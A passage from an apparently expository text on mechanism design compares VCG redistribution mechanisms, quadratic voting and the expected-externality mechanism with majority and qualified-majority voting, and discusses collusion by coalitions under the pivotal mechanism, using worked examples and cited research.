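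Guo (2023), in *Worst-Case VCG Redistribution Mechanism Design Based on the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, gives a simpler mechanism with the same guarantee. For each member, write *x* for the smaller and *y* for the larger of the other two benefits, as fractions of the project's cost. Let [*z*]₊ mean *z* or zero, whichever is larger. Then calculate

*h* = 2/3 + (2/3)[*x* + *y* − 1]₊ + (1/6)[5*x* + 3*y* − 2]₊.

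On top of her cost share, she pays *h* − (*x* + *y*) times the cost if the project goes ahead and *h* − 2/3 times the cost if it doesn't. The next table applies this to the lane, first with Ben's true benefit and then with a much larger one. Negative figures are money received.

| | Ben's benefit is £200 | Ben's benefit is £1,200 |
|---|---|---|
| Ana pays | £450 | −£125 |
| Ben pays | −£125 | −£125 |
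| Cleo pays | −£133 | £300 |
| Money collected | £192 | £50 |
| Money the pivotal mechanism would collect | £450 | £0 |

In the first column, the lane loses less than half of what it would lose under the pivotal mechanism. In the second column, Cleo pays for this. Ben's £125 cannot depend on his own report, so the committee owes it to him even when nobody is pivotal, and the money has to come from her. She loses £250 from paving and must pay another £300 despite having no influence on the decision, so she would have been better off not taking part. Under the zero-rebate lemma, an anonymous mechanism without a deficit can pay rebates only if it drops universal participation, and all the mechanisms in this line of work do so.

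Larger committees proved much harder. For each size, Naroditskiy and colleagues calculated an upper limit on the guarantee by solving the problem for a few especially awkward sets of benefits, and they conjectured that some mechanism always reaches this limit. Seven years later, *An Asymptotically Optimal VCG Redistribution Mechanism for the Public Project Problem* (Guo, 2019) presented a mechanism with a guarantee of (*n* + 1)/(2*n*). It applies a version of the three-member solution to every group of three members, with the other members' benefits held fixed, and averages the results. When total benefits are at least four times the cost, it loses nothing, but neither does the pivotal mechanism, because nobody can be pivotal.

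Guo's 2023 paper used small neural networks to represent the payment rule. An optimisation program found the reports for which each rule performed worst, and the network then trained on those reports. The resulting rules came within 0.0001 of the upper limits, which are 2/3 for four members and 5/7 for five.

| Members | Pivotal mechanism | Guo's 2019 mechanism | Guo's 2023 mechanisms | Upper limit |
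|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 33% | 67% | 67% | 67% |
| 4 | 25% | 63% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 20% | 60% | 71% | 71% |
| 10 | 10% | 55% | 69% | 88% |

Random tests tend to miss a mechanism's worst case, so they can overstate what it guarantees. Guo's ten-member mechanism seemed to guarantee 76.5% on 10,000 random sets of reports, but the exact figure is 68.5%. In *Redistribution in Public Project Problems via Neural Networks*, Wang, Zuo and Guo (2022) trained a ten-member mechanism on random reports that seemed to guarantee 89.6%, which is above the upper limit. When they tested it on reports chosen to expose its failures, it ran deficits of up to six times first-best welfare. They also designed mechanisms to do well on average instead of in the worst case, and these came close to the theoretical best.

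### What happens in very large groups?

The upper limits approach 100% as the group grows, so a very large committee might be able to keep almost everything. Guo proved in 2019 that it can if every benefit is a fraction of the cost with a denominator no larger than some fixed number *C*. Guo calls this a minor assumption, since real currencies have a smallest unit, but the possible loss grows with the square of *C*. When *C* is 10, the guarantee reaches 95% with 100,000 members. If members report to the nearest pound on a £1,200 project, *C* is 1,200, and the same guarantee requires about 1.4 billion members.

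Guo (2026), in *Asymptotically Optimal Public Project Redistribution without Bounded Precision*, removed the assumption. The proof concerns the project's shortfall, which is the amount by which total benefits fall short of the cost, or zero if they cover it. If each member's payment could use the true shortfall, the budget would balance exactly. But the shortfall depends on her own report, so the committee has to estimate it from the others':

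1. **Fill in the missing report.** The committee substitutes each of the other members' reports for hers in turn and averages the resulting shortfalls. For Ana, this means pretending that her benefit is £200 and then £150. The shortfalls are £650 and £700, so the estimate is £675. The true shortfall is zero. The estimates for Ben and Cleo are correct, so the average is £225 too high. The committee collects *n* − 1 times this error, which is £450, so one round does no better than the pivotal mechanism here.
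2. **Estimate the error.** The error follows a known formula that also depends on the total of all benefits. The committee can therefore estimate it by the same substitution and correct the first estimate.
3. **Repeat.** The correction has an error of its own, which the committee estimates in turn. In an idealised version that substitutes from the full list of reports, the average error after *m* rounds is at most the average benefit divided by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*m*. That sum grows without limit, so the error tends to zero. Using only the other members' reports adds a further error, which is small if the group is large enough for the number of rounds.
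4. **Add a surcharge.** The remaining error could leave a deficit, so everyone pays a surcharge large enough to cover it, calculated from the others' reports.

With the right number of rounds, the guaranteed share of first-best welfare is 1 − *O*(1/log log *n*), so for large *n* the possible loss is at most a constant multiple of 1/log log *n*, which tends to zero extremely slowly. Guo reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra found the construction and a first, unreadable proof, which Guo rewrote with AI assistants and checked line by line.

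The result settles what is possible in the limit, but Guo describes the guarantee as informative only for populations in the thousands. The paper's explicit bound first rises above zero at a little over 10,000 members and is about 26% for a million. It exceeds the 50% that Guo's 2019 mechanism guarantees at any size only when there are more than a hundred trillion members. The new mechanism may do better than its bound, since Guo does not know whether the error estimates are as tight as they could be. For a committee of ordinary size, the relevant mechanisms are the small-group ones, which impose charges on people like Cleo.

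### Honesty that is best on average

If each member's payment depended only on her own report, the other members could share it without their own reports affecting how much of it they received. In the late 1970s, Kenneth Arrow and, separately, d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet worked out how to set such payments. Under their **expected-externality mechanism**, each member pays for the average effect of her report on the others, given what everyone believes about their valuations.

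Suppose a committee has two members, A and B, and both know that each valuation is equally likely to be anything from −£300 to £300. A reports *a* and B reports *b*.

1. The committee adopts the proposal if *b* is at least −*a*. Averaged over B's possible valuations, the decision is worth (90,000 − *a*²)/1,200 to B.
2. A receives this amount from B. In the same way, B receives (90,000 − *b*²)/1,200 from A.
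3. The 90,000s cancel, so overall A pays B (*a*² − *b*²)/1,200. If the result is negative, B pays A.
4. If A's true valuation is *v*, her expected wellbeing is (2*va* − *a*²)/1,200 plus an amount that doesn't depend on her report. This is highest when *a* equals *v*.

If A gains £200 and B loses £100, the proposal passes and A pays B £25. Under the pivotal mechanism, A would pay £100 to an outsider. On average, the pair keeps all of the first-best welfare, £100 per decision, while the pivotal mechanism would take half of it.

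But honesty is no longer a dominant strategy. Suppose A would gain £200 from the proposal and learns that B will report a loss of £250. If A is honest, the proposal fails and she receives £18.75. If she reports a gain of £250, the reports sum to zero, the proposal passes, and neither pays the other anything. She then gains £200 and B loses £250. The mechanism works only while members are uncertain about one another in the way the formula assumes.

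The committee also has to get those beliefs right. Cavallo warns of serious incentive problems if it learns them by running the mechanism repeatedly, since members could then misreport in one decision to influence the formula used in later ones. The example also assumes that A's valuation tells her nothing about B's. If some proposals are popular with everyone, A will expect B to value a proposal highly when she does, and the formula's average will be wrong for her.

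A member can also end up worse off for having taken part. If A gains £300 and B is indifferent, A still pays B £75. But before the reports are known, each member expects to gain at least £25 more by taking part than by leaving the decision to the other.

### Quadratic voting

In the two-member example, A pays *a*²/1,200, so doubling her report quadruples her payment. Under the pivotal mechanism in a large, evenly divided group, a member's expected payment is also proportional to the square of her report, although she usually pays nothing and occasionally pays a lot. **Quadratic voting**, which the economist Glen Weyl proposed, turns this average into a fixed price. Members buy votes for or against a proposal, and the cost in pounds is the square of the number they buy, so one vote costs £1, two cost £4 and three cost £9. The side with more votes wins, and each member's payment is shared among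 the others.

A member should keep buying votes until the next one costs more than it is worth to her. When she has *x* votes, a small additional amount costs about £2*x* per vote. An extra vote is worth her valuation multiplied by the chance that it changes the decision. If that chance is the same for everyone, members buy votes in proportion to their valuations, and the total gives the efficient decision. The organisers don't need to know how valuations are distributed. If they set the price too high, everyone reduces their votes by the same proportion.

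Suppose the three households each believe that an extra vote changes the chance of paving the lane by 2%.

| Member | Value of an extra vote | Votes bought | Cost | Received from the others | Net payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | £12 | 6 for | £36.00 | £5.13 | £30.88 |
| Ben | £4 | 2 against | £4.00 | £21.13 | −£17.13 |
| Cleo | £5 | 2.5 against | £6.25 | £20.00 | −£13.75 |

The households vote 6 to 4.5 to pave the lane, and all the money stays with them, apart from rounding. Ben can't increase what he receives by changing his votes, because Ana's payment depends only on her votes.

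But the best number of votes now depends on each member's beliefs about the others, and the pivotal mechanism was designed to make those beliefs irrelevant. If Ana thinks the paving is almost certain and puts the chance that an extra vote changes the decision at 1%, she buys only three votes and the proposal fails. Members of a small committee have good reason to hold different beliefs, since each faces different opponents. In a large group, an extra vote has nearly the same chance of changing the decision for everyone. Weyl and the mathematician Steven Lalley proved that when valuations are independent draws from a known distribution, the share of welfare lost to wrong decisions tends to zero as the group grows.

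## Is a committee better off than under majority voting?

Voting costs the members no money but sometimes leads to the wrong decision. The pivotal mechanism leads to the right decision if members are honest, but the payments can cost more than the better decision is worth. To compare the two, we can take the total value of each rule's decision and subtract the money that leaves the group. Three earlier examples give these totals:

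| | First-best welfare | Majority vote | Pivotal mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paving the lane | £150 | £0 | −£300 |
| Tideman and Tullock's three voters | $10 | $10 | −$40 |
| Bees in the shared garden | £60 | £0 | £30 |

A majority vote on the lane produces the wrong decision but still leaves the households £300 better off than the mechanism would. The mechanism does better only in the garden case, because the beekeeper has far more at stake than her neighbours.

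A committee usually chooses its rule before it knows which proposals will come up, so it needs to know how well each rule does on average.

### When two members disagree

Drexl and Kleiner compare average welfare for two members whose valuations are independent and equally likely to be anything from −3 to 3. First-best welfare is 1. The voting rule is unanimity, so the pair adopts a proposal only if both members favour it.

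A quarter of the time, both members favour the proposal, and it is worth 3 to them on average. It passes under both rules and nobody pays, which adds 3/4 to average welfare. Another quarter of the time, both members oppose it, so it fails under both rules and again nobody pays.

The rules differ only when the members disagree, which happens half the time. Unanimity then keeps the status quo. The pivotal mechanism adopts the proposal if the supporter has more at stake than the opponent, which raises total welfare before payments by an average of 1/2 per disagreement. But whoever gets her way pays the other member's stake, which averages 1. Averaged over all cases, the mechanism therefore gains 1/4 from better decisions and loses 1/2 in payments. Its average welfare is 3/4 + 1/4 − 1/2 = 1/2, compared with 3/4 for unanimity.

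A rule that adopts the proposal unless both members oppose it also averages 3/4.

### Drexl and Kleiner's theorem

Besides the pivotal mechanism and voting, a committee might use a rule that takes account of members' feelings only when they are very strong, so that fewer members have to pay. Drexl and Kleiner look for the best rule among all those without lotteries that are strategy-proof and anonymous, never run a deficit and satisfy universal participation. None of these rules can pay rebates, so under any rule that takes account of how much members care, the members as a group will sometimes lose money.

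Their main theorem assumes that valuations are independent draws from one distribution with **increasing hazard rates**. For supporters, the hazard rate at £100 measures how many valuations lie just above £100, relative to all valuations above £100. If the rate increases, high valuations become rare quickly. In the two-member example, supporters who value the proposal at 1 or more value it at 2 on average, which is 1 above that minimum, while those who value it at 2 or more average only 1/2 above theirs. The same condition must hold for the size of opponents' losses. Uniform, normal and exponential distributions all satisfy it, although the exponential's hazard rate is constant. The condition fails if a few people have stakes many times larger than everyone else's.

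Under these assumptions, the best rule is a qualified majority vote. Let *G* be the average gain of members who favour a proposal and *L* the average loss of members who oppose it. Then calculate

*k* = *nL*/(*G* + *L*)

and round up to a whole number. The proposal passes if at least that many members vote for it. With exactly *k* supporters, their expected gains would equal the opponents' expected losses. If nine members share a building, and supporters of a typical proposal gain £100 while opponents lose £200, *k* is 9 × 200/300 = 6. If gains and losses are equally large on average, *k* is half the committee, which gives simple majority voting.

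To set the threshold, the committee has to know how *L* compares with *G* but, as Schmitz and Tröger (2006) point out in *Garbled Elections*, not how popular proposals tend to be. The pivotal mechanism doesn't require either piece of information.

Shao and Zhou (2016), in *Voting and optimal provision of a public good*, independently reached a similar conclusion for a costly project. They replace anonymity with a condition they call kindness, and the best rule is then to approve the project when the yes votes reach a quota. When members differ in ways known beforehand, a form of committee voting does better on average than every pivotal mechanism.

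### Why a price of zero, or one nobody would pay, is best

Suppose all but one member's reports are fixed and total £100 against the proposal. A strategy-proof rule sets a price at which the remaining member can have the proposal adopted. Now suppose the committee raises this price from £40 to £41.

If her valuation is between £40 and £41, she no longer buys the proposal. She gives up a gain of less than £1, and the others avoid a loss of £100. If her valuation is above £41, she still buys the proposal and pays £1 more. The hazard rate at £40 is roughly the probability of the first case divided by the probability of the second.

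With an increasing hazard rate, raising the price further becomes more favourable as the price goes up. Average welfare may fall at first and then rise, but it can't rise and then fall. The best price is therefore at one end of the range, either zero or so high that she would never pay it, and no money changes hands in either case.

The full proof must also count what the other members pay, since her report affects their prices. Drexl and Kleiner do this by replacing each valuation *v* with an adjusted valuation. A supporter's adjusted valuation is the probability that a valuation exceeds *v*, divided by the probability density at *v*. An opponent's is minus the probability that a valuation is below *v*, divided by the same density. Average welfare after payments equals the average of the adjusted total, counting only the cases in which the committee adopts the proposal.

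In the two-member example, a supporter's adjusted valuation is 3 − *v*, so a member who values the proposal at 0.5 counts as 2.5, and one who values it at 2.5 counts as 0.5. Ideally, the committee would give more weight to a lukewarm supporter than to a keen one. A strategy-proof rule can't do this, because a higher report must never turn adoption into rejection. The best such rule is a vote, which gives all supporters the same weight, and likewise all opponents.

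The adjusted figures also explain why the pivotal mechanism does poorly in that example. If a supporter gains *a* and an opponent loses *b*, the adjusted total is (3 − *a*) − (3 − *b*) = *b* − *a*. The mechanism adopts the proposal exactly when *a* is larger than *b*, so the adjusted total is negative whenever the proposal passes.

### Large committees

To extend the comparison to large groups, suppose valuations are independent and symmetric around a mean of zero, with standard deviation σ.

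1. In a simple majority vote, the winning margin has an average size of about 0.80√*n* votes. The committee adopts the proposal half the time, so the average margin in favour, counting rejections as zero, is about 0.40√*n*.
2. By symmetry, supporters and opponents have the same average stake, E|*v*|. Each vote in the margin is therefore worth E|*v*| on average, and voting achieves a welfare of about 0.40 E|*v*|√*n*.
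3. First-best welfare is about 0.40σ√*n*, so voting keeps a share of E|*v*|/σ.

Under the pivotal mechanism, a committee keeps about half of the gain from an efficient decision, because the rest goes to payments. Under majority voting, it keeps 87% if valuations are uniform, 80% if they are normal, and 71% if the stakes on both sides follow an exponential distribution. The last figure is the lowest possible share for symmetric valuations with increasing hazard rates, since the standard deviation of such a stake can't exceed its mean.

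Voting also does well when proposals vary in popularity. In the earlier example of 100 members whose mean valuation varied between proposals, the payments took about £40 of a first-best welfare of £2,030. By a similar approximation, mistaken decisions under simple majority voting cost about £22. Most proposals are clearly popular or clearly unpopular, so the majority usually decides them correctly, and when it doesn't, the total at stake tends to be small.

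Ledyard and Palfrey (2002), in *The approximation of efficient public good mechanisms by simple voting schemes*, prove a general result of this kind for referendums in which a project goes ahead if enough people vote for it and everyone pays an equal share of the cost. They compare these referendums with "interim efficient" rules. A rule is interim efficient if no other workable rule is better for members whatever their valuations, judged when each member knows only her own. For every such rule, some referendum yields approximately the same total welfare in a large population. Ledyard and Palfrey (1997), in *Interim Efficiency in a Public Goods Problem*, had already proved a similar result and described these referendums as simple rules that give voters a dominant strategy.

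Tideman and Tullock argued that the pivotal mechanism comes close to first-best welfare in large groups. Drexl and Kleiner reply that the best voting rule does too, and that for any given group size it often gives members higher welfare than the pivotal mechanism.

### A majority always prefers the vote

Once members know one another's valuations, at least half of them will like the result of a simple majority vote at least as much as the pivotal mechanism's. This is because the larger side gets its preferred outcome without paying under majority voting, whereas under the mechanism its members may have to pay for that outcome or may get the one they oppose.

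Drexl and Kleiner credit the first result of this kind to a 1977 paper by Theodore Groves and John Ledyard, which proved it for a public good and people with logarithmic utility. Ledyard (2008), in *Voting and Efficient Public Good Mechanisms*, obtained it for the yes-or-no model. Drexl and Kleiner extend it to every rule that satisfies their conditions. Members never receive money under these rules, so the larger side can do no better than win without paying. Drexl and Kleiner suggest that the result may help to explain why groups so often use majority voting.

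But the result is only about how many members prefer each rule, not how much they gain or lose. In the garden, the four objectors prefer the vote because it saves them a total of £30. The beekeeper prefers the mechanism because it leaves her £60 better off, even after she pays £30. A majority vote on which rule to use would ignore the strength of her preference, as would a majority vote on the bees.

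If the five gardeners chose a rule before knowing which of them would want to keep bees, they might choose differently. Someone equally likely to be any of the five would expect to be £6 better off under the mechanism. Drexl and Kleiner use average welfare for their main theorem because a minority may care more than the majority does.

Groves and Ledyard, in *Some Limitations of Demand Revealing Processes*, also put the waste of money first in a list of five limitations of the mechanism. Tideman and Tullock replied that the limitations were not serious enough to make the mechanism unacceptable. Groves and Ledyard answered that nobody had conclusively shown the mechanism to be better than other processes, and that choosing between them required more theory and evidence.

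### When a few people have most at stake

Voting does worst when many members barely care and a few care a great deal. Schmitz and Tröger calculate how badly the best majority rule can do in such cases. They measure its improvement over a random decision as a share of the improvement an efficient decision would bring.

Suppose there are 100 voters, each equally likely to be for or against the proposal, and the two sides have the same average stake. If nobody's stake is more than twice the average, the best majority rule achieves at least 71% of the possible improvement. If stakes can be up to ten times the average, the guarantee falls to 32%. The worst case occurs when a few voters have the largest possible stakes and the rest are almost indifferent, because the votes of people who hardly care can then outnumber the votes of those with the most at stake. With no limit on stakes, voting in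 a large, evenly divided group can be barely better than tossing a coin.

People who hardly care might not bother to vote, which would leave the decision to those who care more. Schmitz and Tröger acknowledge this objection but conjecture that a small cost of voting would change their worst case only slightly.

The pivotal mechanism can do better than voting when a few members have much more at stake than the rest. Suppose each of 100 members has a 5% chance of gaining £1,000 and a 5% chance of losing £1,000, and otherwise gains or loses a few pence with equal chances. Always choosing the option with the higher total value would give the group about £1,250 on average. The mechanism leaves members with about £640 in total after payments, while voting gives them about £400. In large, evenly divided groups with symmetric valuations, the mechanism does better than voting when the average size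 of a member's gain or loss is less than half the standard deviation of the valuations.

Very unequal stakes also change the result for two members. Suppose each stake is £1 with a probability of 90% and £100 with a probability of 10%. When the members disagree, the pivotal mechanism on average improves on unanimity by £8.91 and collects £1.99 in payments. The payment is small because it equals the smaller of the two stakes, which is usually £1.

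Drexl and Kleiner go further and state that the efficient decision rule, and therefore the pivotal mechanism, is optimal whenever hazard rates decrease. Their formula supports this for two members with symmetric valuations, but supports only a weaker conclusion for larger committees. With decreasing hazard rates, a keen supporter has a higher adjusted valuation than a lukewarm one, so the best rule responds to strength of feeling. However, it adopts a proposal when the *adjusted* valuations sum to zero or more, so its decision can differ from the efficient one.

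If stakes are exponentially distributed, for example, the hazard rate is constant. All supporters then have the same adjusted valuation, so the best rule depends only on how many members are on each side. With three members and an average stake of £100, simple majority voting yields £75 on average and the pivotal mechanism £56. If the hazard rate decreased only slightly, these figures would barely change, and voting would still do better.

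### When counting heads reveals too little

A vote can also fail in a large group because the number of supporters doesn't show which side has more at stake. Drexl and Kleiner consider two kinds of proposal that attract the same number of supporters on average, one with a positive average valuation and the other with a negative one. They prove that in this setting the pivotal mechanism does better than any qualified majority rule if the group is large enough.

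For example, suppose 1,000 members are each equally likely to support or oppose any proposal. For half of all proposals, supporters gain £200 each and opponents lose £100. For the other half, supporters gain £100 and opponents lose £200. The efficient rule adopts the first kind, worth about £50,000 each, and rejects the second, so first-best welfare averages about £25,000 per proposal. The pivotal mechanism achieves almost all of this, because the total net gain or loss is so far from zero that members hardly ever pay. Votes don't reveal which kind a proposal is, so even the best voting rule averages only about £1,900 per proposal.

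Voting would keep its advantage under increasing hazard rates if proposals differed only in how many people supported them, and supporters and opponents always had the same average stakes. Ledyard and Palfrey also find that when voters' preferences share a common component, exactly one referendum approximates the efficient result. Their result must depend on votes revealing something about that component, because votes provide almost no information in Drexl and Kleiner's example.

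The pivotal mechanism may also do better if the committee would otherwise insist on *simple* majority voting. According to Drexl and Kleiner, Ledyard concluded that in large populations the mechanism produces higher welfare than simple majority voting if valuations are sufficiently asymmetric. If 600 people would each lose £10 from a proposal and 400 would each gain £100, a simple majority vote rejects it, even though it is worth £34,000 to the group. The mechanism adopts the proposal because the total gains exceed the total losses. Nobody is pivotal, so nobody pays and the group keeps the whole £34,000.

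A qualified majority could solve this problem if proposals always had such stakes. The formula gives a threshold of 91 votes out of 1,000. But the same threshold would let 91 supporters pass a proposal that gave each of them £10 and cost each of the 909 opponents £100. The pivotal mechanism works for both kinds of proposal, and nobody has to predict which will arise.

General conclusions are harder to reach when members' valuations are correlated. Drexl and Kleiner still show that voting is best when hazard rates increase and a high valuation for one member makes high valuations for the others less likely, in a particular technical sense. When high valuations tend to occur together, the best rule usually depends on the details of the distribution. Schmitz and Tröger (2012), in *The (sub-)optimality of the majority rule*, also find that majority voting is often, but not always, the best anonymous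 rule with a dominant strategy.

### What if the committee relaxed the conditions?

If a committee is willing to treat its members differently or to decide partly by lot, it can often do better than voting by using the sampling scheme, which leaves one member out of the decision and gives her the others' payments. Drexl and Kleiner's theorem therefore doesn't show that voting is the best rule a committee could use. They calculate that with four members and valuations uniform between −3 and 3, expected welfare is 1.125 under voting and about 1.219 under the sampling scheme. First-best welfare in this case is 1.4, and the pivotal mechanism leaves 0.725 after payments.

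They describe the sampling scheme as the best balanced mechanism for valuations symmetric around zero. This can't be true for every committee size, because with three members and the same distribution, voting yields 36/32 and the scheme yields only 1. The next table shows a similar pattern for normally distributed valuations with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of £100.

| Members | First-best welfare | Pivotal mechanism | Simple majority vote | Sampling scheme |
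|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £69 | £38 | £60 | £56 |
| 10 | £126 | £65 | £98 | £120 |
| 100 | £399 | £200 | £318 | £397 |

Leaving out one member discards a third of the information in a committee of three, but in a committee of ten or more it does much less damage than majority voting does by ignoring how strongly everyone feels.

Drawing the excluded member at random gives everybody the same chances beforehand, but two people with identical valuations may fare very differently afterwards. Drexl and Kleiner cite experiments in which people cared about fairness both before and after the draw, which is one reason a committee might keep to rules without lotteries.

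A committee can also combine a vote with fixed payments between members. Athanasiou and Valletta describe rules in which the committee sets payments that sum to zero before anyone reports, and adopts the proposal only if every member accepts it on those terms. For the lane, Ana might pay £500, of which Ben gets £225 and Cleo £275. All three would accept, and they would keep the whole gain of £150. But if the committee had set Ben's compensation at £190, he would have refused.

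*On public good provision mechanisms with dominant strategies and balanced budget* (Kuzmics and Steg, 2016) shows that rules of this kind maximise welfare among those that make honesty a dominant strategy, balance the budget exactly and leave nobody worse off than under the status quo. For a buyer and a seller, such a rule amounts to a fixed price that each can accept or refuse. Different members face different terms, so these rules are not anonymous unless all payments are zero.

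Requiring universal participation seems to matter less than requiring a dominant strategy. Without the participation requirement, the committee could pay rebates by charging members who don't change the decision, and the best rule becomes hard to calculate. Drexl and Kleiner's numerical results suggest that voting is still often the best choice. If honesty only has to be the best strategy on average, the expected-externality mechanism removes the trade-off between good decisions and lost money.

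Whether the committee is better off also depends on who receives the payments. If it counts none of the payments as a loss, the pivotal mechanism achieves first-best welfare, and no voting rule can do better. If it counts a fraction *f* of them as lost, the mechanism achieves a share 1 − *f*/2 of first-best welfare in a large, evenly divided group. With normal valuations, majority voting achieves 80%, so the mechanism does better if *f* is below about 40%. With uniform valuations, *f* has to be below about 27%.

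If a committee exchanges payments with a similar one, *f* is effectively zero. Drexl and Kleiner's ranking applies to a committee that must send its payments away and receives nothing in return.

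## Can members gain by acting together?

Honesty is each member's best choice only if her report does not affect what the others report. Members who plan their reports together can sometimes do better by lying. Suppose Fay and Gus each value a proposal at £10, and Hal would lose £60 from it. If all three are honest, the total is −£40, so the committee keeps the status quo and Hal pays £20 for blocking the proposal. If Fay and Gus instead agree to report £100 each, the total is £140 and the proposal passes. It would still pass, by £40, if either Fay's or Gus's report were removed, so neither is pivotal and neither pays.

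| | Honest reports | Fay and Gus report £100 each |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Status quo | Adopted |
| Fay | £0 | £10 |
| Gus | £0 | £10 |
| Hal | −£20 | −£60 |
| Total value of the decision | £0 | −£40 |

The lie works because the committee leaves out only one report at a time. When it leaves out Fay's £100, Gus's £100 still outweighs Hal's loss. Fay and Gus could have achieved the same result by reporting £60 each.

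A majority vote would also have adopted this proposal, by two to one. But under the pivotal mechanism, two allies can beat any number of honest opponents. If ten people would each lose £60, Fay and Gus can win by reporting £600 each and pay nothing, although they would lose a majority vote by ten to two. Tideman and Tullock concede that suitably designed coalitions can exploit their process, as well as every other method they know of, and Groves and Ledyard also list manipulation by coalitions as a limitation.

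### Can the allies trust each other?

Suppose Fay makes the agreement and then reports an honest £10. The total is £50, so the proposal still passes, and she still pays nothing. But without Gus's report the sum would be −£50, so he pays £50 for something worth £10 to him. Fay's results look like this:

| | Gus reports £100 | Gus reports £10 |
|---|---|---|
| Fay reports £100 | £10 | −£40 |
| Fay reports £10 | £10 | £0 |

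If Gus keeps his word, Fay gains nothing by breaking hers. Hal cannot do better either, since blocking the proposal would cost him £200. The three reports are therefore a Nash equilibrium. Bierbrauer and Hellwig (2015) point out in *Robustly Coalition-Proof Incentive Mechanisms for Public Good Provision are Voting Mechanisms* that a member who is not pivotal can tell the lie her allies want without making herself worse off.

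However, if Fay has any doubt about Gus, she does better to be honest, and he can reason the same way about her. Secret reports encourage such doubts because neither can check what the other wrote. Gus would still discover a betrayal from his £50 bill. If he and Fay are friends, or will need each other's help on later decisions, the risk of being found out may hold them to the agreement.

A third ally makes the plan safer. If Ida also values the proposal at £10 and all three report £100, any one of them can go back to an honest report without costing the other two anything.

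The allies can also misjudge the opposition. *On Coalition Incentive Compatibility* (Green and Laffont, 1979) gives an example in which two supporters value a project at 1 each and an opponent values it at −3. If the supporters report 3 each, they get the project free. But if the opponent reports −5, each supporter pays 2 for something worth 1. Larger reports make the allies more likely to win, but can also lead to larger payments if the opposition is stronger than expected. A limit on reports doesn't prevent collusion. If nobody may report more than £1,000 in either direction, Fay and Gus can report £1,000 each and beat a single opponent without paying, whatever he reports.

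### What if the opponents organise too?

Suppose two supporters would gain £20 each and two opponents would lose £15 each. With honest reports the total is £10, the proposal passes, and each supporter pays £10. If all four double their figures, the proposal still passes but each supporter pays £20, which uses up the whole gain. If they all treble them, each supporter pays £30 and would have been better off without the proposal.

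The pairs may exaggerate by different amounts. If the supporters are honest, the opponents can block the proposal without paying by reporting losses of £40 each. The supporters could respond by reporting £80 each, and the opponents could then raise their reports again. A pair wins without paying only if each of its members reports at least twice as much as each member of the other pair. If the supporters report £100 each and the opponents report losses of £90 each, the proposal passes and each supporter pays £80. The risk of meeting another coalition may discourage cautious members from lying. If both pairs lie anyway, the pair that reports more wins, even if it has less at stake.

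Opponents acting together don't always need to report extreme values. In an example from Bierbrauer and Hellwig, ten people share the cost of a project at 4 each. Seven of them value it at 3 and three value it at 10. If the project goes ahead, the seven lose 1 each and the three gain 6 each, so the efficient decision is to approve it. Nobody is pivotal. But if the seven all claim that the project is worth nothing to them, the committee rejects it, and again nobody is pivotal. Each of the seven avoids a loss of 1, and the ten together forgo a net gain of 11. The false reports are plausible, so nobody could detect the lie from the reports alone.

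### How much is there to gain?

Tideman and Tullock work out how the incentive grows with the size of the coalition when a group is choosing an amount of a public good. They assume that *N* allies have equal benefits and equal cost shares, and that all want more of the good. Each ally reports as if she received the whole coalition's benefits, so her report moves the amount *N* times as far as an honest report would. Each ally's gain over honest reporting is proportional to (*N* − 1)², so each member of a group of three gains four times as much as each member of a pair, and each member of a group of eleven gains a hundred times as much. People who want less of the good can form coalitions in the same way.

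Green and Laffont study a yes-or-no decision. They assume that the allies can enforce their agreement and have the same beliefs about everyone else's reports. Whatever combined figure the allies want to report, they do best to divide it equally. In a large population, the best figure for each ally is close to the coalition's *combined* valuation. For *n* allies who each value the proposal at *v*, we can see why by treating the probability density of the other reports' sum near zero as a constant, *f*:

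1. If each ally reports *w*, their joint report changes the decision with a probability of about *nwf*. This is worth *nvwf* to each of them.
2. Each ally's expected payment is about *w*²*f*/2, as it is for a member acting alone.
3. The difference, *f*(*nvw* − *w*²/2), is highest when *w* equals *nv*. Compared with an honest report of *v*, each ally gains (*n* − 1)²*v*²*f*/2.

Tideman and Tullock's square rule also applies here, as long as the coalition is small compared with the group. Suppose each ally values the proposal at £100, and the other members' valuations have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of £100. With 100 other members, each member of a pair expects to gain about £2 by colluding. With 10,000, each expects to gain about 20p, which is hardly worth the time it takes to arrange. But five allies among the same 10,000 would each expect to gain about £3.20.

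Green and Laffont prove that small coalitions stop being a threat as the population grows, assuming that valuations are independent and normally distributed with a mean of zero. The probability that some coalition could gain any fixed sum per member, such as £1, tends to zero if coalitions are smaller than the sixth root of the population (ten people in a million). The paper's introduction gives the limit as the square root, but the proof supports only the sixth root. Coalitions as large as the square root could still gain. A hundred allies who value a proposal at £100 each, among 10,000 other people, could make its adoption almost certain and gain about £16 each. A thousand such allies among a million could gain just as much each.

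Green and Laffont rely on practical obstacles to deter larger coalitions. Such groups are hard to hold together, their exaggerated reports are easy to notice, and an informer can join them. These obstacles are plausible in a national poll, but a pair on a committee of ten faces none of them.

### Could a different mechanism prevent collusion?

No mechanism that always takes the efficient decision can make honesty a dominant strategy for every coalition. Bennett and Conn proved this in *The group incentive properties of mechanisms for the provision of public goods* (1977), and Green and Laffont proved it independently. Green and Laffont also showed that the impossibility holds even if the mechanism must guard against coalitions of only one size, as long as honesty must remain dominant for individuals.

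For pairs, the proof reuses the argument about balanced budgets. Let the pair's valuations be *a* and *b*, and suppose the other reports sum to zero. If the pair is to have no reason to lie, it must face a Groves mechanism as though it were one person. Its combined payment must then be the same amount, *K*, whether the proposal passes or fails, because neither decision costs the others anything on balance. But each of the two also faces a Groves mechanism individually, so their free terms must satisfy

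*h*_A(*b*) + *h*_B(*a*) = *K* + max(*a* + *b*, 0).

This equation differs from the one for a balanced budget with two members only in the constant, and the same four cases show that no free terms can satisfy it.

The theorem concerns a coalition's combined wellbeing, which assumes its members can compensate one another. It also assumes the committee doesn't know who is allied with whom. If the committee knows that Fay and Gus always act together, it can treat them as one member with a valuation of £20. They would then have to pay £60 to overrule Hal, so they would leave the status quo in place.

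Bierbrauer and Hellwig ask which mechanisms survive if the conditions on coalitions are stricter. Their allies cannot pay one another. A joint lie must leave no ally worse off and at least one better off, nobody may gain by departing from it alone, and no smaller group within the coalition may have a workable plan to break away. The mechanism must also treat members alike, and it must resist individual and joint lies whatever members believe about one another. Even so, only voting rules remain. The proof has two main steps:

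1. **Everyone pays the same amount, which depends only on the decision.** If Gus could lower Fay's payment without affecting the decision or his own payment, the two of them would have a profitable lie.
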